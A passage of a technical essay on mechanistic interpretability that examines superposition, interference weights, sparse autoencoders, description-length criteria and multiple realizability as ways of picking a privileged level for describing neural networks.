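No readout of $h$ can distinguish features 1 and 3 both active at 1 from feature 2 alone active at 0.618, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. Some pairs can still be read correctly. If neighbours 1 and 2 are both active at 1, each reads 1.309, and the bias brings both readings to exactly 1.

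Sparsity makes the collisions rare but never eliminates them. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, the only active features will be two non-neighbours on 3.6% of inputs. If each is active on 1%, the figure is about 0.05%. Making the features ten times rarer therefore makes these collisions about 75 times rarer.

Elhage and colleagues explain superposition as a tradeoff between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. In a linear network, the benefit of extra features never outweighs the interference. A ReLU can change this because negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can make small positive interference negative.

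### How much can a readout recover?

Spreading the directions out differently would not remove the overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the lower bound for $d$ directions $w_i$ of length 1 in $m$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

For five features in two dimensions the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between two features must be at least 0.06. If twenty other features each have a value of 1 and their contributions have random signs, a readout will typically be off by about 0.27.

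How much harm this does depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues work out the case of two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A linear readout can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout makes mistakes only when both features are active, and it explains a fraction

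$$1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of the variance, which is 89% when $p = 0.1$ and 99% when $p = 0.01$. So a linear probe (a simple test of whether one can read a property from a network's activations) may score badly on a feature that the network stores quite well.

When there are many features, the width needed to recover them depends mainly on how many are active at once. If at most $k$ are active, a single linear map that works for every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each input needs a width roughly proportional to $k$, provided the feature directions meet certain mathematical conditions.

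A transformer's next layer applies a matrix and then a simple function such as ReLU, rather than running such a search. A researcher with better tools could therefore recover a feature's value accurately even when later layers cannot, and that value would then poorly predict what the network does next.

Computing with features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must compute, for each pair of features in a list, whether both are active. A layer of width $m$ can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with $m$. But if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to handle any ordering of such a list, it can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ outputs. A width-$m$ layer has about $m^2$ weights, and each holds only a few bits, which is too little information to specify more outputs. The limit applies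 to a family of tasks, and a particular task might need far fewer resources.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the simulated network is a strong candidate for a privileged level. To find it, researchers need to identify both the features and the connections between them.

### Interference weights

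Researchers at Anthropic have studied these connections in two notes. In the first, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when two layers hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too, which they call weight superposition.

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one interpretable component on another, which we find by multiplying the weight matrices between them. In the pentagon example, the virtual weights are the 25 entries of $W^{\mathsf T}W$. The network's task is to copy each feature, so an ideal network would have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and zero everywhere else. In place of the zeros, the actual network has ten weights of 0.309 and ten of −0.809. These are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour and exist because features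 share dimensions.

Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights that the larger network would have, so a single virtual weight can be part real and part interference. Under the second, a virtual weight counts entirely as interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The pentagon's 0.309 entries are pure interference under the first definition, but whether they are interference under the second depends on the inputs. For example, the weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is harmful when features 1 and 3 are active, because it helps produce the false reading of feature 2. The same weight is useful when features 1 and 2 are both active, because it makes up for what the bias subtracts.

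To see which weights were dependable, Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random seed. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not.

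This is what we would hope to find if the larger network is the right level. Two networks share the real connections, while the interference comes from how each packs its features together. In Knox's terms, a description without interference would have some autonomy from the underlying details. However, the comparison was easy because the features were known and were the same in both networks.

Interference weights can be as large as real ones. Olah and colleagues found many such weights in a second toy model they built, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to approximate a more complicated set of connections. They had already seen a similar overlap in size in a language model's feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In such cases, removing all weights below a certain size would discard real connections and keep false ones.

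### A one-layer transformer with 331 million weights

In the second note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model has a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied out the matrices that connect tokens, positions, features and output scores. Because the network has no normalisation step, the resulting weights are the same in every context.

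The expansion produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of weights in the original. Training could not set them independently. For example, the direct path from the current token to the next one has almost 17 million virtual weights, one for each pair of tokens, but they all come from two tables of about a million numbers each. Changing the tables to improve the weight for one pair usually disturbs the weights for many others.

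One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. When the text has reached "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although its three main paths each rank a different token first: "ely" for the attention path, "ATION" for the MLP path and "Mrs" for the direct path. "E" wins because all three paths score it fairly highly. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of that connection are tokens, so the example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

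Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the score of token $j$, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training text. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. If the source has activity 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.00001 scores 0.000045, whereas a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

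Helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing the weight, so a positive score means the weight improves predictions. This is a more direct test, but it can take an enormous amount of text to determine the sign of the average, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

The largest virtual weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes useless. A feature for Chinese text had sensible large weights towards the bytes that begin Chinese characters, but a feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights towards Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to which weights were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed at moderate effectiveness, but the most effective were all helpful. In each family of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful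 one.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. They measured the loss in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | Large |

The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, and uniform guessing would give 8.32, so removing 85% of the virtual weights loses only about 1.4% of what the model gained over guessing. But the remaining 50 million weights are still about 17 times the size of the original network, and pruning to roughly the original size damages the model badly.

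They also estimated how many weights a perfect filter would have to keep. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful, and 12.7% had no effect. Because the helpful and harmful groups were similar in size, and a weight with a tiny effect could easily fall on either side of zero, this doesn't show that almost half of the virtual weights belong to real circuits. Still, tens of percent were helpful by a statistically significant margin.

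A less strict filter looks more promising. If the effects of separate weights add up, keeping the most helpful 2.43%, about 8 million weights, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still nearly three times the size of the original model. Preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. But weights interact, so removing many together may do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

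Turner and colleagues doubt that any other scoring method would do much better with these tokens and features as the variables. They think a better basis, or choice of variables, may exist, since the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. For example, the model might treat many tokens alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech. One connection between groups could then replace thousands between tokens. In a better basis, they would expect to be able to discard the vast majority of the weights as ineffective or harmful. Some researchers look for new units by decomposing the weights themselves.

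That hope is reasonable and gives researchers a way to recognise success, but it isn't yet evidence that such a basis exists. Some of the transcoder's features also have several meanings, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so this model's density may not be typical.

### Two claims about closure

The claim that features form a closed level can refer to the features with all their virtual weights, or to the sparse circuit left after removing the interference.

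The pentagon is exactly closed if we keep all the virtual weights. The five feature values determine $h$, and the 25 virtual weights and the biases then give the right output for every input, including the collisions. The transformer that Turner and colleagues studied is nearly closed in the same sense. Its virtual weights reproduce its output exactly if we add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses.

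The sparse circuit for the pentagon keeps only the biases and five weights, one connecting each feature to itself. If active features always have a value of 1, this circuit predicts the network's output perfectly when at most one feature is active, but is wrong whenever two or more are. When each feature is active 10% of the time, it is wrong on about 8% of inputs. Its errors depend on how the feature directions overlap, which the circuit leaves out.

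Closure is fairly easy to achieve when a description includes all the virtual weights. Such a description omits only the transcoder's error, so it is closed for much the same reason as a complete list of a gas's molecules. A closed sparse circuit would be a more important discovery, because it would show that researchers could leave some details out.

A small increase in loss is also weak evidence that the sparse circuit is closed, because loss measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well a description predicts the network. Removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" very slightly improves the text predictions but makes the description less accurate, since the real network does raise the score of "utions". A pruned model could even have a lower loss than the original and still predict the original's mistakes poorly. The interchange interventions described earlier would be a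 better test because they compare the description's outputs with the network's.

The comparison with physics is weaker here. An effective theory such as thermodynamics has far fewer variables than the theory beneath it, but describing the tiny transformer by its features increases the number of variables. Researchers replace 1,024 neurons with 4,096 features, and 2.9 million weights with 331 million. They hope to remove more detail later than they added, but so far they have not been able to remove enough to make the description as small as the original network.

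Sparsity and readability are good reasons to use features. Only a few features are active on any one input, so an account of a single prediction may be short even if the full catalogue is long. A longer description may also be useful if people can understand each part of it. But thermodynamics is privileged because it lets us predict a gas's behavior from very few variables, and neither reason shows that features do the same. Someone who thinks features are privileged in that way needs a different argument or a much smaller set of virtual weights.

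### What the dictionaries leave out

In larger models, features also fall short of closure because the tools that find them don't reproduce the network's activations completely. If $h$ is an activation vector and $\hat h$ is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the remainder $h - \hat h$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't describe.

Shi and colleagues collect several measurements of this remainder. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained fraction of the variance follows

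$$0.186 + 2.708\,D^{-0.317},$$

where $D$ is the number of dictionary entries. By this formula, about 31% is unexplained with 16,000 entries and about 22% with a million, and no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%. The last figure is an extrapolation and could be wrong. A bigger dictionary also brings other problems, such as splitting one feature into several.

The remainder is not pure noise, since Engels and colleagues could predict part of it from the activation with a linear formula. They could predict its size better than its direction. Larger dictionaries also tend to do poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Marks and colleagues came closer to testing closure when they removed the remainders in the residual stream from a circuit model built with sparse autoencoders. The model then performed far worse, so the features alone were not enough to reproduce the behaviour.

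Superposition is not the only possible cause of this. Sparse autoencoders may miss properties that are active most of the time, because the training penalty discourages entries that are usually active. They may also need many entries to approximate a property that the network represents along a curve. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has derived the 18.6% floor from the mathematics of overlapping directions.

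An attribution graph traces how a network arrived at one output on one prompt, and it shows where the features fall short. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the output, and its edges show their direct effects on one another. Where the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP's output, researchers add an error node that supplies the difference. With the attention patterns fixed, the graph matches the original output exactly, but only when the error nodes are included.

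Researchers use two scores to measure how much of the influence passes through error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines completeness as the average fraction of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that affect the output most. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence from input to output that travels along paths with no error nodes.

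The replacement score is usually lower because a path has to avoid errors at every step. Shi and colleagues report that a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), whose features can contribute to several later layers, had a completeness of 0.80, a replacement score of 0.61 and an average path length of 2.3. If each step independently has an 80% chance of avoiding an error, a path of that length avoids errors with probability $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. Ordinary transcoders had a completeness of 0.78 and an average path length of 3.7, for which the same rough calculation gives 0.40, close to their actual score of 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from shorter paths rather than better features at each step.

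Results from 2026 vary. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The best method in *Cross-Layer TopK* scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, with 360 features active per token. These experiments used different set-ups, so the scores can't be used to infer a trend. Even in the *CLT-Forge* results, about a fifth of the influence passes through error nodes, and in the *Cross-Layer TopK* result the share is close to two fifths.

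Neurons do not have this problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from MLP neurons, and the complete set has a replacement score of 1.0 because nothing has been replaced. When only 10 to 100 units can be active per token, one family of transcoders scores higher than the neurons, while another does not. Features can therefore give a more complete account than the same number of neurons, depending on the transcoder's training, but using all the neurons remains the easiest way to avoid an unexplained remainder.

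### Can researchers ignore interference?

A defender of the sparse circuit can say that interference is noise. It doesn't help the network, and training reduces it as far as the limited space allows. If the aim is to learn which mechanisms a model has acquired, the real weights are what matter, and including connections such as "IN" to "utions" would make the explanation worse.

Olah and colleagues think it likely, or at least roughly true, that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that its truth may determine whether researchers can ever explain a model through its weights or will have to study it one prompt at a time.

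The results from the tiny transformer give this view some support. In the sample of 7,765 weights, the combined effect of the helpful weights was about 13 times as large as that of the harmful ones, so interference seems to do modest harm on ordinary text.

Noise from overlapping features averages out only if nobody chooses the input to prevent it. Suppose 100 features are each slightly active, at a value of 0.1, and each has an overlap of 0.06 with one feature that matters. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.06. If someone chooses an input for which all the contributions have the same sign, the total is 0.6. A bias that removes a disturbance of 0.06 may not remove one of 0.6.

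This is one proposed explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, and Shi and colleagues describe the evidence for it. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small changes more than tripled as superposition formed. For simple classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between the directions for different classes to calculate which small change would do the most damage. Attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

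The evidence from larger networks is weaker and partly contradictory. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks were more strongly correlated with interference when the network had less room for its features, but they measured the overlaps between features only at the network's final stage. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct more robust image classifiers more accurately, which could be because those classifiers have less superposition, but there could be other reasons. Bereska and colleagues, using another measure, found that the effective number of features sometimes increases as a network becomes more robust. So superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability in small networks, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause in large ones.

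Until someone settles this, a researcher who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour can't discard a connection just because it rarely matters on ordinary text, since an attacker can search for inputs where it does matter.

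## Can description length pick out the right level?

A description with more parts can still be the more economical one, if the extra parts make each input cheaper to describe. The minimum description length principle turns this trade-off into a single number. To communicate some data $D$ with the help of a model $M$, we send the model first, and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the data. The total is

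$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

bits, and this scheme is called a two-part code. The principle recommends the model with the smallest total. For neural networks, the proposal is that the right level of description is the one with the shortest two-part code. If this worked, a calculation would settle the choice that closure leaves open.

### A small dictionary against a large one

Suppose the data are activations with 500 dimensions, and two sparse autoencoders reconstruct them equally well. Each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is a direction made of 500 numbers. At 16 bits per number, an entry takes 8,000 bits. To describe one activation, we list its active features, giving each one's place in the dictionary and an 8-bit value. The place takes 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024 entries and 14 bits in one of 16,384.

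| | 1,024 features | 16,384 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bits for the dictionary | 8.2 million | 131 million |
| Active features per activation | 20 | 15 |
| Bits per active feature | 18 | 22 |
| Bits per activation | 360 | 330 |
| Total for 1 million activations | 368 million | 461 million |
| Total for 10 million activations | 3.61 billion | 3.43 billion |

The larger dictionary takes 123 million more bits to specify but saves 30 bits on each activation, so it gives a shorter total description only beyond about 4.1 million activations. At one activation per token, that is roughly thirty novels of text. By this measure, the right level changes from the small dictionary to the large one as the amount of text grows, even though the network stays the same.

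The preferred dictionary can change again as the number of activations grows. If a dictionary of about a million entries needed only 11 active features per activation, at 28 bits each, it would give a shorter total description than the 16,384-entry dictionary after about 375 million activations.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the two-part code to sparse autoencoders. They encode a network's activations, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the researcher sets. Because the bits for the activations grow with the data and the bits for a fixed dictionary do not, they compare dictionaries by the bits per activation. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, this is at most about

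$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The formula gives 1,405 bits for a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active at a time. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance.

They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure seems to come from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary autoencoder still has the shorter description, but by a much smaller margin.

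At this extreme, a researcher can't safely ignore the dictionary's size. With a million activations, they could store each one as a dictionary entry and would then need only about 20 bits to identify which one occurred. But the dictionary would grow by 5,376 bits for each activation.

Their main experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many sizes, kept the ones with the same reconstruction error, and compared description lengths. The narrowest dictionaries contained small patches or blurry patterns, and the widest contained entries that looked like whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging because most people would have picked strokes, but it comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged the features by looking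 at them.

They use a toy case to explain feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can store A and B as two entries, or it can store three: A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-entry version always has fewer active entries on average, so an autoencoder trained for sparsity will tend to split. Whether splitting also shortens the description depends on how often A and B occur together. If they are independent, two entries take 0.938 bits per input and three take 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, two entries still take 0.938 bits but three take 0.685, so splitting makes it shorter.

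### Dividing up the weights

A short code for activations can leave out most of what makes a network complicated. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that larger dictionaries have more connections between their entries, even when the layer connecting them is simple. (The tiny transformer's 2.9 million weights became 331 million in this way.) They therefore divide up the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components,

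$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c,$$

where each $P_c$ is as long as the whole list and can involve many neurons in several layers.

What they encode is the set of components that the network uses on each input, with the strength of each component's contribution. In the ideal version, the cost for one input is

$$\sum_{\text{active } c} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\big),$$

where $r_c$ is the component's rank, the number of independent directions its matrices read from, added up over the layers. The number $\alpha$ is the precision in bits.

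This number decides how finely the method divides the network. Take two rank-one components that are both active on a fraction $b$ of inputs, while exactly one of them is active on a fraction $s$. Merging them saves an index when both are active and wastes $\alpha$ bits when only one is, so it shortens the description if

$$b \log_2 C > s\,\alpha.$$

With 1,024 components, an index costs 10 bits. If $\alpha$ is 5, the pair should merge when they occur together more than half as often as they occur apart, and if $\alpha$ is 20, only when they occur together more than twice as often as apart. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges into one component, which is the original network. Braun and colleagues say that $\alpha$ controls the resolution, so the researcher chooses a scale before the minimisation begins.

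The ideal objective is too hard to minimise directly, so the working method uses approximations. On the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one component per feature. The components' directions were almost exactly right (an average cosine of 0.998), but they were about 11% too short. In a harder test, on a 50-neuron network that approximates 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the method found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components but kept the one needed for a given input, the output usually changed little. When they removed that one as well, the error rose sharply. Some components also computed part of a second function, and this was more common when the computation was spread over two layers.

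These successes took a lot of tuning, and the method required too much compute for anything but toy models. The method also depends slightly on the network's layers, because rank is a property of a layer's matrix. The same computation can look more complicated when it is spread over two layers than when it is in one.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed this with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They divided each matrix into rank-one pieces and trained small functions to predict how much of each piece is needed to process a given input. During training, they removed random amounts of whatever was predicted to be unnecessary and penalised any change in the output. This version was easier to tune, fixed the problem of shortened components, and worked on slightly larger models than before.

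### Proofs as descriptions

We can also measure an explanation by how much it shortens a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes 16.8 million runs even for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Someone who knows how the model finds the maximum can cover many inputs with one argument.

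In the method that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, researchers turn an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed bound on its performance. They want a tight bound, and they try to minimise the computation the proof requires rather than the number of bits. The tightness of the bound measures how faithful the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. Where an explanation is only approximate, small errors like the interference between overlapping features may mostly cancel in practice, but the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up in the same direction. This can make the bound too loose to be useful. They suggest that guarantees for the typical case might avoid this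 problem. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy to the output, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from the proofs.

This criterion doesn't select one level either. One explanation might give a proof of 95% accuracy that takes a million steps, and another a proof of 80% accuracy that takes ten thousand. Someone still has to decide whether the extra 15 percentage points justify the extra computation.

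### Do sparse autoencoders find canonical units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made this hope testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). This definition is close to the strongest sense of a privileged level.

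To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They also used two autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. A transplanted entry that duplicates existing information usually makes the reconstruction worse, because that information is now counted twice, while an entry that adds missing information improves it. They found entries of both kinds. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where that entry was active.

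To test whether entries are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the entries of the 49,152-entry dictionary instead of on activations. It rewrote each entry as a combination of about four "meta-latents" from a list of 2,304. An entry for Einstein was broken down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

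Sparsity is the likely cause. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six dictionary entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one active entry.

I don't think the Einstein result shows that the entry is nothing but its parts, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the entries' directions. Braun and colleagues argue instead that the Einstein direction overlaps with the physics direction because the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to both, and that a decomposition of the weights should find those mechanisms. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

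### Which oddities come from the tool?

Splitting might reflect how a network organises its concepts, or it might be a side effect of the method. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming anything about where the data came from. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is active. An optimal dictionary therefore can't keep both "base64" and "digits in base64" as ordinary overlapping features, even if the network has both. It must either split the broad feature into separate features for different kinds of base64 text, or keep the broad feature off when the narrow one is active, which researchers call absorption.

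Dorrell also shows that widening a dictionary keeps refining its categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own entry. The training objective rewards this splitting, so we learn little about the network from it. The same is true of dense antipodal features, which are pairs that point in opposite directions and are active much of the time. The theory covers ideal dictionaries rather than any particular autoencoder design, though Dorrell found that real autoencoders met the conditions on the data they were trained on.

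*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* views splitting more favorably. Greenspan and colleagues compare the splitting of a "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer to the way some quantities in physics look identical at low resolution and separate at high resolution. That would make splitting a reasonable property of a description with an adjustable scale, but the comparison gives no reason to call one scale the right one.

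Dictionaries also change when only the random starting weights change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Description length doesn't help choose between such dictionaries, because two with the same size, sparsity and error have the same length by the formula above, even if most of their entries are different.

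A good score on the usual tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right level of description either. Shi and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### The code, the tolerance and the inputs

The shortest description depends on how we write descriptions down. In the example with properties A and B, splitting seemed to save about a quarter of a bit when the two often occurred together, but only because the code describes each entry separately. If we instead use one code for all four possibilities (neither, A, B, both), the two dictionaries need the same number of bits, 0.680, because each can be translated into the other. This change of code removes the advantage of splitting without changing the network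 or the data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves give a similar example. A code that records whether an input is a bird only if the input is an animal is shorter than one with separate entries for birds and other animals. If half of all inputs are animals and half of those are birds, the first code takes 1.5 bits per input and the second takes 1.62.

Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another can lengthen the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator. Defenders usually cite this result in reply, but it doesn't cover the codes in these methods, which aren't general-purpose languages and whose description lengths can differ more with every input. A better reply is that there is a reason for choosing this code. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe features separately because people need to understand them separately. I find that a convincing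 reason to use the code, but it makes the resulting level right for human readers, which is a weaker claim than being right for the network.

Tolerated error matters just as much. Leask and colleagues list the sparsity and error of their GPT-2 dictionaries, so we can work out the bits per activation from the formula, allowing 7 bits for each value:

| Dictionary entries | Active per activation | Bits per activation | Mean squared error |
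|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 768 | 35.2 | 584 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 788 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 904 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1,035 | 1.14 |

A researcher who accepts an error of 2 should use the dictionary with 3,072 entries, and one who accepts 1.5 should use the one with 12,288. A defender of description length could compare the dictionaries across a range of tolerances instead of at just one. If one description stayed shortest over a wide range, that would be a good reason to consider it special, like the ten modes in the spectrum with a gap. None of these dictionaries obviously does so, but they all used the same sparsity penalty, so the test is weak.

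The shortest description also depends on the choice of inputs. In the 500-dimensional example, an entry takes 8,000 bits. If it saves 100 bits whenever its feature occurs, the feature has to occur 80 times to offset that length. A feature that occurs once in ten million activations would need about 800 million activations, and with less data the shortest description leaves it out. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour. Dorrell's conditions depend on the data too, and real autoencoders failed them more and more as the test data became less like the training data. The training distribution seems the natural choice for explaining the network's history, because it shaped the network, but people also want to know what the network will do on inputs unlike its training data.

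### Short descriptions of the wrong mechanism

The most serious problem is that a description can be short and accurate and still be wrong about how the network works. Braun and colleagues give a neat example. Take a network that can do many tasks, and train a separate specialist network of the same shape for each task, with no regard for how the original does them. Call the specialists' weights $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$, and define one last component to make up the difference:

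$$P_C = \theta - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

The components now add up exactly to the original weights, and on any input a single specialist matches the original's performance. This is an excellent description by a simple count of the components needed, but the specialists may be unrelated to the original network's mechanisms.

Their solution is to count components as unused only if they can be removed, partly or completely and in any combination, without changing the output. The fake decomposition fails this test because removing some specialists while keeping $P_C$ generally leaves weights that don't work. Even 100 unused components give $2^{100}$ combinations, before counting partial removals, so researchers can only estimate or sample.

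This rescues the method from the counterexample, but it relies on a causal test rather than on description length. Requiring the components to add up to $\theta$ helps in a similar way. A transcoder can describe a simple linear layer with ever more and narrower features, whereas Braun and colleagues argue that their losses are lowest with a single component for the whole layer. Codes for activations lack these safeguards, so an autoencoder uses bits on any activity that varies a lot, including activity that doesn't affect later layers. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set by the effect on the model's loss instead, which helps, although two different mechanisms can have the same loss.

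## Do different networks carry out the same algorithm?

The case for treating an algorithm as the right level of description is stronger if separately trained networks share it. This is the argument from multiple realizability, and philosophers worked out its strengths and weaknesses long before anyone applied it to trained networks.

### Putnam, Fodor and their critics

Putnam argued that physically different systems, perhaps a human and an octopus, can both be in pain, so pain is not identical to any one physical kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* states the conclusion cautiously, for at least some kinds of mental state.

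Fodor extended the argument from states to laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that reductionism places too strong a constraint on sciences such as psychology. His best-known example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, notes, shells or entries in a ledger, so a physicist would need a long list of unrelated materials to state the law. The law belongs to economics because economics groups all of these together as money.

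Jaegwon Kim used this variety to argue against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade that all happen to be jadeite, the results are little evidence about nephrite, so they don't support a law about jade in general. Similarly, if the physical bases of pain have nothing relevant in common, findings about one give no reason to expect the same of another. Fodor's position requires the bases to differ enough to block a reduction while still being similar enough to obey one law.

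Elliott Sober objected that a lower-level explanation of one case still explains that case even if others work differently. The higher-level explanation covers more cases, while the lower-level one gives more detail about each, and he saw no objective rule for preferring either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists him among the critics who deny that a reduction must match each higher-level kind with a single lower-level one.

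Knox's 2024 account of levels suggests a defence against Kim. The bases can be made of different materials as long as they share large-scale variables that screen off the remaining details, and one can test whether they do. This defence is less effective against Sober, who can agree that the details make no difference to the law but still insist that they explain the individual case.

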